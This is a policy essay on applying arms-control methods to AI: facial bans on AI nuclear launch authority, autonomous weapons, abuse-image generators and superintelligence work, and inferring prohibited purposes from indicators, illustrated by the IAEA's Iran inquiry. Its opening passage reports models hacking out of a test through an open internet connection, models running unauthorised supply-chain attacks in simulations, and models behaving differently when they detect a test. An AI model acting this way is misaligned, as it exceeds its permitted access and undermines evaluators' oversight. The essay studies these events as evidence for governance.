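Many safety researchers would worry more about an exemption that is too narrow than one that is too broad. AISI's test caused trouble, but it also revealed behaviour that AISI says nobody had seen so clearly in the real world before. A ban on running models without safeguards might have prevented the incident, but a criminal's victims might then have been the first to discover the behaviour. Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", rather than an end to such tests, in a response quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

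Restrictions would probably most affect researchers outside governments and large companies, which can afford lawyers, secure buildings and resident inspectors. All five members of Wang's team describe themselves as independent researchers, and one of the tests they used, AgentHarm, involves asking models to carry out harmful tasks. If every such test required a licence, the team might never have found that a safety score could reward a program for always giving the same answer.

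Biology offers some evidence about the size of this cost. The United States tightened its controls on dangerous germs after the anthrax attacks of 2001. A 2010 study of anthrax and Ebola research by Dias and colleagues found that the number of papers and researchers had grown, helped by much more public money, but that each million dollars of funding produced between a half and a fifth as many papers as before. The tighter controls may have made the research much more expensive.

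Researchers can also do some of the work under tighter conditions. In September 2026, two months after the incident, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations put no real project at risk, but some models can detect that they are in a test and may behave differently. AISI had left internet access open in July partly to make the test more realistic.

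A compromise modelled on the CWC's 100-gram rule would exempt experiments on small or already public models from declaration, but require a registered site, a restricted network and outside monitoring for tests on the most capable unreleased models. Under such a rule, Wang's team could have worked without a licence, while AISI would have had to close or monitor the connection that Mythos 5 used. The boundary would need regular revision, because this year's open models may be harmless to test but next year's may be able to attack real software.

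## AI activities that might be prohibited on their face

A ban needs no exemptions if nobody has a legitimate reason to do what it forbids, and inspectors need not ask about motives if they can recognise a violation by looking at it. An activity that meets both conditions is prohibited on its face. Drafters can check a candidate with three tests:

- The activity has no permitted version, because no civilian, scientific or protective purpose requires it.
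- Somebody who can examine it can recognise it from observable features, such as its parts, its training data or what it does when it runs.
- A new name or a new stated purpose does not rescue it.

The CWC contains a good model for banning something on its face. Whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose, but a shell counts if it was "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing such chemicals. The American M687 artillery shell of the 1980s held two liquids in separate canisters. Firing broke the discs between them, and the shell's spin mixed the liquids into sarin in flight. No peaceful activity needs a shell like that, and anyone who opens one can see how it works, so its owner could not pass it off as a smoke shell.

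Older chemical shells are harder to identify than the M687, whose design includes a part that similar permitted shells never need. American forces filled the same older 155 mm casing with either mustard gas or white phosphorus, which makes smoke, so an inspector would have to test the contents. Most of the AI activities considered here have no feature that only prohibited work would need.

| Activity | Nearest innocent neighbour | No permitted version? | Recognisable on examination? | Proof against relabelling? |
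|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | AI that advises on a launch | Yes, if states renounce automatic retaliation | Yes, from inside the command system | Mostly |
| Weapons that select and attack people without human control | A drone that needs a soldier's approval | Disputed | In the software, until somebody changes it | Depends on the definition |
| Generators built for child sexual abuse material | A filter that detects such material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
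| Models trained mainly on weapons data | Models for defence or filtering | No | Often | No |
| AI that improves its successors without human direction | AI-assisted research | No | Rarely | No |
| Development meant to produce superintelligence | A large commercial model | Disputed | No | No |

### Authority to launch nuclear weapons

An AI system has launch authority if its output can start a launch without any further human act. A launch-advice tool might read radar and satellite data, estimate the chance that an attack is under way and list the president's options, but officers must still enter codes before a missile can fly. The same model could do either job, depending on whether the command system around it lets it send the codes itself.

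The Soviet Union came close to this line with a system called Perimeter. Once leaders switched it on in a crisis, it monitored the country for nuclear explosions and checked whether the high command could still communicate. If the command fell silent, launch authority passed to duty officers in a bunker. Replacing those officers, the last human step, with software would have crossed the line.

No civilian or scientific purpose requires giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but there is a military argument for it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Automatic retaliation does not depend on a leader surviving the first strike and being willing to respond, so a state that fears a surprise attack on its capital might want it. States that adopted a ban would have to reject that argument,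 much as parties to the CWC gave up retaliation with gas.

Governments readily reject the idea of giving AI control of nuclear weapons. However, they have made no formal commitment to renounce it, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Biden and Xi's statement in Lima in November 2024 is a political declaration about human control, with no means of checking compliance. In autumn 2025 Mexico sponsored a United Nations resolution that pressed nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of nuclear command, but such resolutions are not binding either.

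Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a chance to go further at their spring 2026 review conference. South Asia Monitor's *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe* reports that the first draft of the final document referred to human control over nuclear weapons. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, supported some version of the wording. Russia called it unnecessary, and the last draft omitted it, saying only that discussion of emerging technologies should continue.

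Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That infers a lot from one government's objection, since InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the wording. Keeping the wording would not have produced an agreed text anyway. The conference ended on 22 May without a final document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* cites diplomats who said the main reason was that the American delegation insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme that Iran would not accept.

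An engineer with full access to a country's nuclear command system could easily recognise a violation, but anyone else would find it nearly impossible. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study by a Washington think tank, uses nuclear command as its example of an AI application that an adversary probably could not observe. No nuclear power is likely to allow an inspection, because a rival that understood the command system would know how to disable it. Even a state that did allow one could change the software after the inspectors left.

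The ban would also miss a more likely danger. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission and helps it interpret large streams of data. The ban would allow this use. But if a president has a few minutes to decide and always follows the machine's assessment, the result differs little from an automatic launch. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. These might include a second source of warning data that does not pass through the AI system, or a rule that two officers assess the evidence before they see the system's recommendation. Such safeguards would do more good than the ban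 alone, but they regulate a permitted activity, and inspecting the equipment is not enough to judge whether a state's safeguards are adequate.

### Weapons that attack people without human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members ended their latest review conference on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the members decide by consensus, and that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. In place of treaty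 negotiations, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will then decide whether to make it binding.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. They could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who warns that a ban is hardly a success if the states that make or use the weapon don't join it.

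The experts have at least made progress on a definition. *Rolling text*, the GGE on LAWS's working draft of December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still meets the description if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. Some delegations wanted to drop the word "lethal" because, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, they considered lethality an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic. Their objection is reasonable for a ban that depends on observable features. The draft kept the word but also covers systems used only to damage objects.

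This definition covers weapons that hardly anyone wants to ban. The American Phalanx gun has defended ships since 1980 by finding and shooting at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. So the draft prohibits only autonomous weapons that break the laws of war, for instance because nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. Applying that rule requires a legal judgement about circumstances, so looking at the weapon alone is not enough. The draft also lets states keep unlawful systems for training and for developing countermeasures, in "the minimum quantity necessary". That limit is useful for missiles but means little for software, which is easy to copy.

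Autonomous weapons that target people are a narrower category that comes closer to being prohibited on its face. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the experts' latest draft did not ban them. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to forbid any that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or that have people as their target profile. The first part closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. An army might answer that a gun guarding an empty minefield endangers only intruders. The ICRC would reply that intruders can surrender too, and that these weapons are likely to spread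 to police forces and armed groups.

The ICRC's wording is also harder to evade by relabelling than a ban on weapons "without human control". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group that references to control should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control". On that reading, an officer who picks an area on Monday could still be in control of a drone that chooses and kills somebody there on Tuesday. Under the ICRC's proposal, the officer's role would not matter, because a person's presence triggered the attack.

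Recognising the weapon is harder, because a drone that needs a soldier's approval before every strike can have the same airframe, camera and explosive as one that doesn't. The difference may be a single setting. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U drone that could reportedly find targets by itself and found an Nvidia Jetson module, a small computer that robot makers and hobbyists also buy. Software that recognises people doesn't prove much either, because a weapon designed to spare them also needs it. Testers could put a dummy in front of the drone and see whether it attacks, but the owner could change the setting afterwards.

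CNAS suggests avoiding this problem by banning all small armed drones, regardless of their software. An inspector could recognise them by their size and payload. But the rule would also forbid drones that soldiers steer all the way to the target, and armies that depend on such drones would refuse it.

### Generators of child sexual abuse material

More than 170 states have joined a 2000 UN protocol that requires them to criminalise producing and distributing child sexual abuse material. Fewer laws cover the AI tools that make it, though the European Union's AI Act now bans marketing them. In Britain, the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for possessing, making or supplying an image generator "made or adapted" for creating such images.

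A generator built to produce abuse imagery usually consists of an ordinary open image model and a small add-on file trained on photographs of abuse. It meets the tests for prohibition on its face more clearly than anything else on the list. No medical, artistic or protective work requires it. Police who seize a computer can look at the training images stored beside the file, and authorised investigators can run the model to see what it produces. The law forbids the output itself, so calling the generator an art project does not exempt it.

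The closest legitimate counterpart to a generator of child abuse images is a filter that blocks them on a website. Both learn from the same kind of photographs, which police forces and a few child-protection bodies may lawfully hold, so the tools have to be told apart by their output. The filter returns a score, while the generator returns a picture. Somebody could use the filter's score to steer a generator, much as the drug researchers reversed their toxicity score, but they would have to build the generator as a second tool, which would itself be recognisable.

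General image models need to be judged differently. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to more than five billion images, included over 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used parts of the collection to train the Stable Diffusion models, apparently without meaning to include such images. Even a model trained on clean data may combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult pornography. Whether such a model is lawful has to depend on its safeguards, which need to be tested. British testers risked breaking the law if a test produced an illegal image, so in November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection groups do this testing.

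Not every country bans every form of this material. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appear to show children, because making them need not involve a real child. American prosecutors can still use obscenity law, which requires a jury to judge the particular image. Even the clearest case on the list therefore depends on a moral judgement by legislators, although once they have made it, the police have little left to interpret.

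### Models trained mainly on weapons data

No treaty bans a model because of its training data. Such a ban looks attractive because a dataset can be specific enough to suggest what the model is for. For example, a developer would not need thousands of records on how to spread anthrax to build a customer-service chatbot.

Training a model on weapons data is hard to prohibit on its face because many people have permitted reasons to do it. An army may want a model trained on its manuals, like the one EdgeRunner AI built. A missile-defence programme needs the radar signatures of missiles, and a team that cleans up old chemical dumps needs to know how nerve agents break down. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a filter that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, which must distinguish dangerous questions from students' homework.

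A developer could also avoid a rule against training a model "mainly" on weapons data by adding other data. With one billion tokens of weapons data, adding slightly more than a billion tokens of newspaper articles brings the weapons share below half, though the model is still trained on every weapons document. If the developer instead used the weapons data to fine-tune a model already trained on 15 trillion tokens, the share of the total would be less than one hundredth of one per cent. A limit low enough to catch this would also cover ordinary chatbots, because their training data includes encyclopaedias and history books that describe weapons.

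Drafters could write a narrower rule about the scoring that guides a model's training. Code that gives a molecule a higher score for being more lethal to humans is a distinctive part, like the paired canisters in the M687, and renaming the project would not remove it. But such code can also serve a protective purpose. The OPCW's working group, for example, recommends searching for gaps in the schedules, and that search may have to look for lethal molecules. A ban that exempts only work that the OPCW supervises could be workable, and it would be close to a facial ban for everyone else.

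### AI that improves its own successors

In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed limits on AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The fear is that this could become a loop, with each model designing a better one faster than people can check the results. No government has turned the proposal into law.

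Taken literally, the category includes some famous and harmless work. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. Each version trained on games that earlier versions had played, and no human chose the moves. In 2025 DeepMind reported that its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, had found a faster way to do one calculation used in training the Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so an AI system had slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

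People set AlphaEvolve's goal and decided whether to use its result, which separates ordinary AI-assisted research from the loop that the scientists feared. But a human decision leaves little evidence except a record. Both kinds of work would use the same chips to repeatedly write code, train small models and compare their scores. A laboratory could also assign one employee to approve every change. If that employee accepted 200 changes in an afternoon without understanding them, the laboratory could still describe the work as human-directed.

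A better-worded rule could require a named person to approve each new model before training starts and to be able to explain what has changed since the last one. An auditor could check the approvals and question that person. This would be useful for a laboratory that allows audits, but it would govern how permitted research is done, and an inspector could not detect a breach by looking at the machines.

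### Development meant to produce superintelligence

A statement published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. More than 100,000 people, including Hinton and Bengio, have signed the statement.

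Supporters of a ban could argue that developing superintelligence has no permitted version for now, because nobody can yet do it safely. Opponents expect such a system to cure diseases and would not accept that premise. Even if the supporters are right, the activity could not be recognized in time, because the ban has to apply before anyone finishes a system, and only a finished system would be superintelligent. Until then, a project that aims at superintelligence looks much like one that aims at a better chatbot, and they may even be the same project.

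Work aimed at superintelligence differs from other AI work mostly in how the developer describes it. The American company Safe Superintelligence put the goal in its name in 2024, and Meta named its research division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. A ban on pursuing superintelligence would cover developers that state the aim openly, but only until they changed their names. A treaty that relied on the term might also seem to cover ordinary software, such as a program that sorts post, because American government documents now call all AI "super intelligence".

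### How far better definitions could extend the list

General-purpose development does not qualify as an activity prohibited on its face, and better wording would not change that. A general model has many uses, some of them permitted, so each stage of its development has a permitted version. CNAS compares a pledge of "no AI" with a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. States of that period would never have agreed to give up industrialization, though they did try, with mixed results, to restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, submarines and poison gas.

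Narrow applications can pass, but the clearest one may do so because it has no military value. CNAS found that military value is the most important factor in whether states want to restrict a weapon, and that many successful bans cover weapons that were not especially effective. Few generals want to hand over nuclear launch decisions to AI, but far more want drones that can attack soldiers after the enemy has jammed the radio link, and the talks on those drones have gone badly.

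Definitions have nevertheless made vague categories recognisable before. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions forbids weapons that scatter small explosives, but its definition exempts a weapon if, among other things, it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can detect a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it. An inspector with a scale and a technical manual could check most of these conditions. The ICRC's trigger wording would similarly clarify what is prohibited for autonomous weapons, and a rule on scoring code would do so for chemical models.

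New instruments can also help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts how inspectors under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but had a different warhead. A comparable instrument for AI would have to show what software will do, and continue to work after the software is updated. CNAS mentions two possibilities, continuous monitoring and building the permitted function into the hardware. For example, a drone might have a firing circuit that works only when it receives a signal from a soldier's handset. An inspector could examine that circuit, and the drone's owner could not remove it with a software update, but jamming the signal would disable the drone.

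Detailed definitions also become outdated. In 1899 several states agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders into the wind at Ypres, without using projectiles. CNAS infers that a ban on a weapon nobody has built yet works better if it describes what the weapon is intended to do instead of specifying technical details. But following that advice seems to require the inquiry into purpose that a facial ban is supposed to avoid.

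The 1995 ban on blinding lasers shows how drafters can reduce the conflict. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, the same phrase the CWC uses for shells. The rule depends on the designer's intention, but engineers can largely infer that from the beam's power and wavelength. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or to dazzle people temporarily, which is probably one reason they accepted the ban.

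A rule prohibiting an AI activity on its face could work where the forbidden aim gives the product a distinctive part, as with an abuse-image generator or a weapon triggered by people. A training run aimed at superintelligence has no such part, so governments that want to stop the pursuit of superintelligence would have to forbid innocent projects too, just as the Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions for digging harbours.

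## Inferring a prohibited purpose from circumstances

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had made about uranium. He found none, and noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb.

Flyorov had noticed what inspectors now call an indicator, a circumstance that makes a purpose more or less likely without proving it. Inspectors and intelligence services use indicators when no part of an object reveals its use. The usual indicators can all have innocent explanations too.

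| Circumstance | Why it looks suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The owner may be hiding a violation | Trade secrets |
| Heavy guarding | The site seems to matter more than its stated product | Dangerous or valuable materials |
| Military ownership | Armies want weapons | Armies also run hospitals and vaccine laboratories |
| Staff | Weapons experts work there | Specialists change jobs |
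| Procurement | The buyer hides behind other companies | Sanctions block ordinary purchases |
| Scale | Capacity far exceeds what the stated product needs | Planned growth, or poor planning |
| Missing publications | Scientists have gone quiet | Patents, competition or a failed project |

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) Physical Model is a reference work that describes each major step in producing and using nuclear fuel, along with its signs. It grades those signs as strong, medium or weak by how specific they are to one process. A large electricity supply, for example, is little evidence of enrichment, because a steelworks needs one too. Individual inspectors use the model, as do the teams that evaluate whole countries (Feldman and Reed, 2017, *Updating the Physical Model for Open Source Analysis*).

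### One prohibited site in a hundred

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sites are prohibited, and that disguised procurement occurs at 80 per cent of the prohibited sites and 20 per cent of the innocent ones. Inspectors would find it at 80 prohibited sites and 1,980 innocent ones. A site with disguised procurement would therefore have about a 4 per cent chance (80 ÷ 2,060) of being prohibited.

The same calculation is easier to extend in the form of odds:

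odds after the evidence = odds before × (rate at prohibited sites ÷ rate at innocent sites)

Before any indicators are considered, the odds that a site is prohibited are 1 to 99. Each indicator is 80 ÷ 20 = 4 times as likely at a prohibited site as at an innocent one, so three independent indicators multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, giving odds of 64 to 99, or a probability of about 39 per cent. All three would appear at 51 prohibited sites and 79 innocent ones. That is a good list of places to inspect, since it cuts 10,000 sites to 130, but a government that punished everyone on it would be wrong about three times out of five.

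If the indicators appear at 60 per cent of innocent sites instead, each ratio falls to 1.33 and all three together raise the probability only to about 2.3 per cent. An indicator can be useful even if it is uncommon at prohibited sites. One that appears at 30 per cent of prohibited sites but only 1 per cent of innocent sites raises the probability to 23 per cent by itself.

The starting estimate also matters. After seeing the three good indicators, a government that began by thinking one site in five is prohibited would put the probability for this site at 94 per cent, while one that began at one in a hundred would put it at 39 per cent. Both could be reasoning correctly from the same evidence. Nobody knows the true rates, because few prohibited sites have been confirmed and the best hidden ones are missing from the record.

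### Iran's "possible military dimensions"

From 2002, the IAEA grew increasingly concerned that military organisations in Iran were doing undisclosed nuclear work. The IAEA (2011) set out the basis for these concerns in a report annex. Some of the activities had civilian as well as military uses, while others were "specific to nuclear weapons" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *IAEA Report*). In July 2015, when Iran concluded a nuclear deal with six world powers, it also agreed to answer the IAEA's remaining questions by the end of the year.

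The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) covers 12 areas, from procurement to fitting a warhead on a missile. The agency compared its indicators in each area with Iran's explanations. It then considered the nature, amount and coherence of all the information together, without giving probabilities.

Detonators show how hard it was to judge a single object. Iran had developed a type that could set off explosives at several points within a millionth of a second, as a bomb that compresses a uranium core requires. Iran said it had wanted safer detonators after a series of accidents, and listed five. The IAEA found that these did not fit the dates and were unrelated to the detonator programme. Iran later listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran also said its oil industry needed the devices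 for cutting equipment in deep boreholes. The IAEA accepted that this use exists, but by Iran's account the industry had identified the need only around 2007, several years after the development work. The agency concluded that the detonators were relevant to a nuclear weapon and that their civilian and conventional military use was growing.

The evidence about staff was similarly mixed. A foreign expert who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme worked in Iran between 1996 and 2001. Iran confirmed this but said he was helping to make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that can be made with explosives. The IAEA also had information that Iran had installed a large cylinder at its Parchin military complex in 2000. The cylinder matched an explosion chamber in the expert's publications that was designed to contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of high explosives.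 The match strengthened the suspicion, though nanodiamond makers also use explosion chambers.

The IAEA asked to visit that part of Parchin in February 2012. Satellite images then showed Iran covering the main building, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground over a wide area. When the agency's director general entered the building in September 2015, the cylinder was not there. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples contained no explosive compounds or precursors that would have supported that claim. They did contain two particles of apparently processed uranium, which the IAEA considered too few to show a link with nuclear material. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account and that the work at the site had "seriously undermined" verification.

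Some evidence became weaker on review. The IAEA downgraded one indicator that Iran had made a neutron source for a bomb. It also decided that several kilograms of apparently missing uranium were within the margin of error of its measurements. Iran had bought equipment through companies that concealed the final user, but sanctions gave it a reason to do that even for its declared programme. The computer modelling was harder to explain away because some of it was useful only for a nuclear explosive.

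The IAEA concluded overall that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device", and that some activities continued afterwards. It found that these had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and it had no credible indications of such activities after 2009. The conclusion describes what Iran did but leaves open what its leaders had decided to do with the results. A diplomat quoted in elEconomista's *Iran had coordinated effort relevant to nuclear weapons work IAEA* said there was "no smoking gun" but that Iran did not have a clean record either.

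### New evidence after 2015

The IAEA's board closed its consideration of the matter in December 2015. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and the IAEA later obtained it. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places Iran had never declared. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that these places had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

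*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, by three analysts critical of Iran (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), summarises the underlying findings. In 2015 the IAEA had information about at least one large test of a hemispherical explosive system, and Iran denied any such work. Ten years later the agency assessed that Iran had carried out four full-scale tests in 2003. That makes the earlier phrase "feasibility and scientific studies" look too mild.

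The newer findings still concerned past activity. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* concludes that they contain clear evidence of violations but none of a current illicit programme. The Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* argues that the lack of evidence of diversion to military purposes confirms that the programme is peaceful. Iran blamed the uranium particles on sabotage.

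On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The board could make this finding without deciding whether Iran wanted a bomb. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the IAEA lost access to most of them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer say where Iran's enriched uranium is, including an estimated 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan, but not what the vehicles carry. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

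### Related indicators and deliberate deception

Three indicators raise the probability of a prohibited purpose to 39 per cent only if they are independent, and they seldom are. A military site usually has guards and publishes little, whatever work it does. Suppose, as before, that 80 per cent of prohibited sites and 20 per cent of innocent ones are military-owned. Suppose also that, among military sites, 95 per cent of the prohibited ones and 90 per cent of the innocent ones have guards, and that the same rates apply to missing publications. The three indicators together then raise the probability to only 4.3 per cent, barely more than military ownership alone.

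Separate reports can also share a source. If three intelligence services repeat one defector's story, an inspector has one source. In the Iran inquiry, much of the information on the missile warhead came from a single collection of documents supplied by member states. The IAEA visited two workshops described in the documents and found that their features matched the descriptions. The visits were an independent check that the workshops existed, but they could not show what the workshops had made.

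A deceiver can also change the rates, for example by removing indicators from prohibited sites. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran did this by clearing locations before inspections, moving equipment and giving false explanations. They add that the IAEA obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired the agency's confidential documents, including questions for upcoming inspections. If concealment reduces the share of prohibited sites showing each indicator from 80 to 30 per cent, finding three independent indicators raises the probability that a site is prohibited to only 3.3 per cent.

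The other method is to make innocent sites look suspicious. A government that puts soldiers around every vaccine factory makes guards useless as a sign of weapons work, without having to hide anything at the real weapons plant.

Concealment can also indicate a prohibited purpose, as at Parchin, but an army may clear a site to protect conventional weapons. Iran gave a similar reason when it refused to discuss some of its modelling of explosives. Governments have drawn the wrong conclusions from such behaviour, notably in Iraq, Sudan and North Korea.

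### Ordinary secrecy at AI laboratories

Flyorov's inference would mislead an intelligence analyst who applied it to AI today. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and the amount of computation used to train it, citing competition and safety. Commercial laboratories have good reason to keep strict security, because a thief could carry away their main product on a portable drive. Several of the largest also sell to armed forces, so they employ people with security clearances and run models on classified networks.

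Huge amounts of unexplained computing power are also normal. Companies build data centres before they have customers for them and do not announce every experiment. Developers of general models can use almost any number of chips.

Suppose secrecy, strict security, defence customers and unexplained computing power each appear at 95 per cent of prohibited AI projects and 90 per cent of large commercial laboratories. Even if the four indicators were independent, finding all of them would raise the probability that a site houses a prohibited project from 1 per cent to only about 1.2 per cent. These percentages are guesses, but the result would be similar for any indicators found at nearly every large laboratory.

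### Signs of misuse in chemistry

The OPCW working group on AI examined a similar problem in March 2026. Chemical software and remote laboratories make two traditional indicators, staff and procurement, less reliable. A weapons project that uses them may not need a foreign expert like the one in Iran, and its purchases may appear under the remote laboratory's name.

The group recommends that the OPCW develop a list of indicators that national authorities could use to recognise misuse of AI, and keep it up to date with help from governments and technical experts. It suggests several signs that a company running chemical-design software might notice:

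- requests involving scheduled or highly toxic chemicals without a legitimate purpose
- repeated or escalating high-risk requests
- anonymous or proxy access for sensitive work
- rapid design of new precursors without a clear commercial or research reason

Two of these already require a judgement about purpose, so they help less than they seem to. A company would have to know why a customer wanted a molecule before it could decide whether the request was a warning sign. Anonymous access is easier to detect but may be common among people who value privacy. Suppose that 10 of a platform's 100,000 users are planning an attack, and that 8 of those 10 hide their identity, as do 5 per cent of the other users. Only about one in 600 of the anonymous users would then be an attacker.

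Escalating requests are a more promising indicator because they form a pattern over time that a curious student is less likely to produce. But the group gives no error rates for any of its indicators. It also notes that misuse can result from mistakes or inexperience, so even a correct alarm does not establish a hostile purpose.

### Indicators that might still work for AI

Training data is a more promising sign of a prohibited purpose than secrecy. The Zhousidun dataset labelled missile components on American and allied destroyers, and ChatBIT's developers used military dialogue. An ordinary commercial laboratory has little reason to collect either. Merely having dangerous data is weaker evidence, because a team that wants to remove material about biological threats from a model's training text has to identify it first. Inspectors would need to check whether the developer trained the model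 on that material or filtered it out.

The tests that a developer runs on its models show what it counts as success. A test of whether a model can rank warships as targets suggests a military customer. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are much more ambiguous, since safety teams run them too. The developer's response to the scores might help clarify its purpose, because adding safeguards after a high score is different from training until the score rises. Even this can mislead. OpenAI, for example, deliberately trained gpt-oss for dangerous abilities in order to assess the model's risks.

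Staff backgrounds are informative mainly when they connect organisations. According to information available to the IAEA, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led Iran's suspected weapons work before 2003 and later headed a new defence research organisation. The ChatBIT paper revealed a military link through its list of institutional affiliations. But an AI company that hires a virologist may be building a safety filter. The evidence on data, evaluations and staff consists of individual cases. Nobody has measured how often these signs appear at innocent laboratories, so inspectors cannot calculate how much weight to give them.

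A mismatch between what an operator declares and what its machines do may be the strongest circumstantial sign of a prohibited purpose. A company may declare little in order to protect trade secrets, but that does not explain a false declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes devices that would compare the traffic between chips with the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which a data centre would keep a register of what its chips did and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation. A verifier would test the register by repeating part of the declared work, which requires a computing site that both sides trust.

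Honest errors could also make this indicator less informative. Discrepancies affected 70 per cent of declarable chemical transfers in 2024. If they were as common in AI declarations, and appeared at 90 per cent of prohibited sites, finding one would raise the probability that a site was prohibited from 1 per cent to only 1.3 per cent. Inspectors would have to let operators correct their mistakes, then count only the discrepancies that remained unexplained. If those appeared at 60 per cent of prohibited sites and 5 per cent of innocent ones, finding one would raise the probability to 11 per cent.

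An employee's testimony could then matter a great deal, because it does not come from the same meters and records. If a credible witness came forward at 30 per cent of prohibited sites and 1 per cent of innocent ones, such testimony and the unexplained discrepancy would together raise the probability of prohibited work to 78 per cent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews will be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a less certain assessment, because their success depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The caution seems justified for a secret state project, whose organisers can choose loyal staff and threaten their families.

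An operator may also refuse to answer or to admit inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states could then presume a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Presuming a violation would be unfair to a company that refused an open-ended search of its code, since most of its competitors would refuse too. The presumption would be more reasonable if the agreement had specified in advance which records and machines the operator must show.

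## Dual-use sites that governments misjudged

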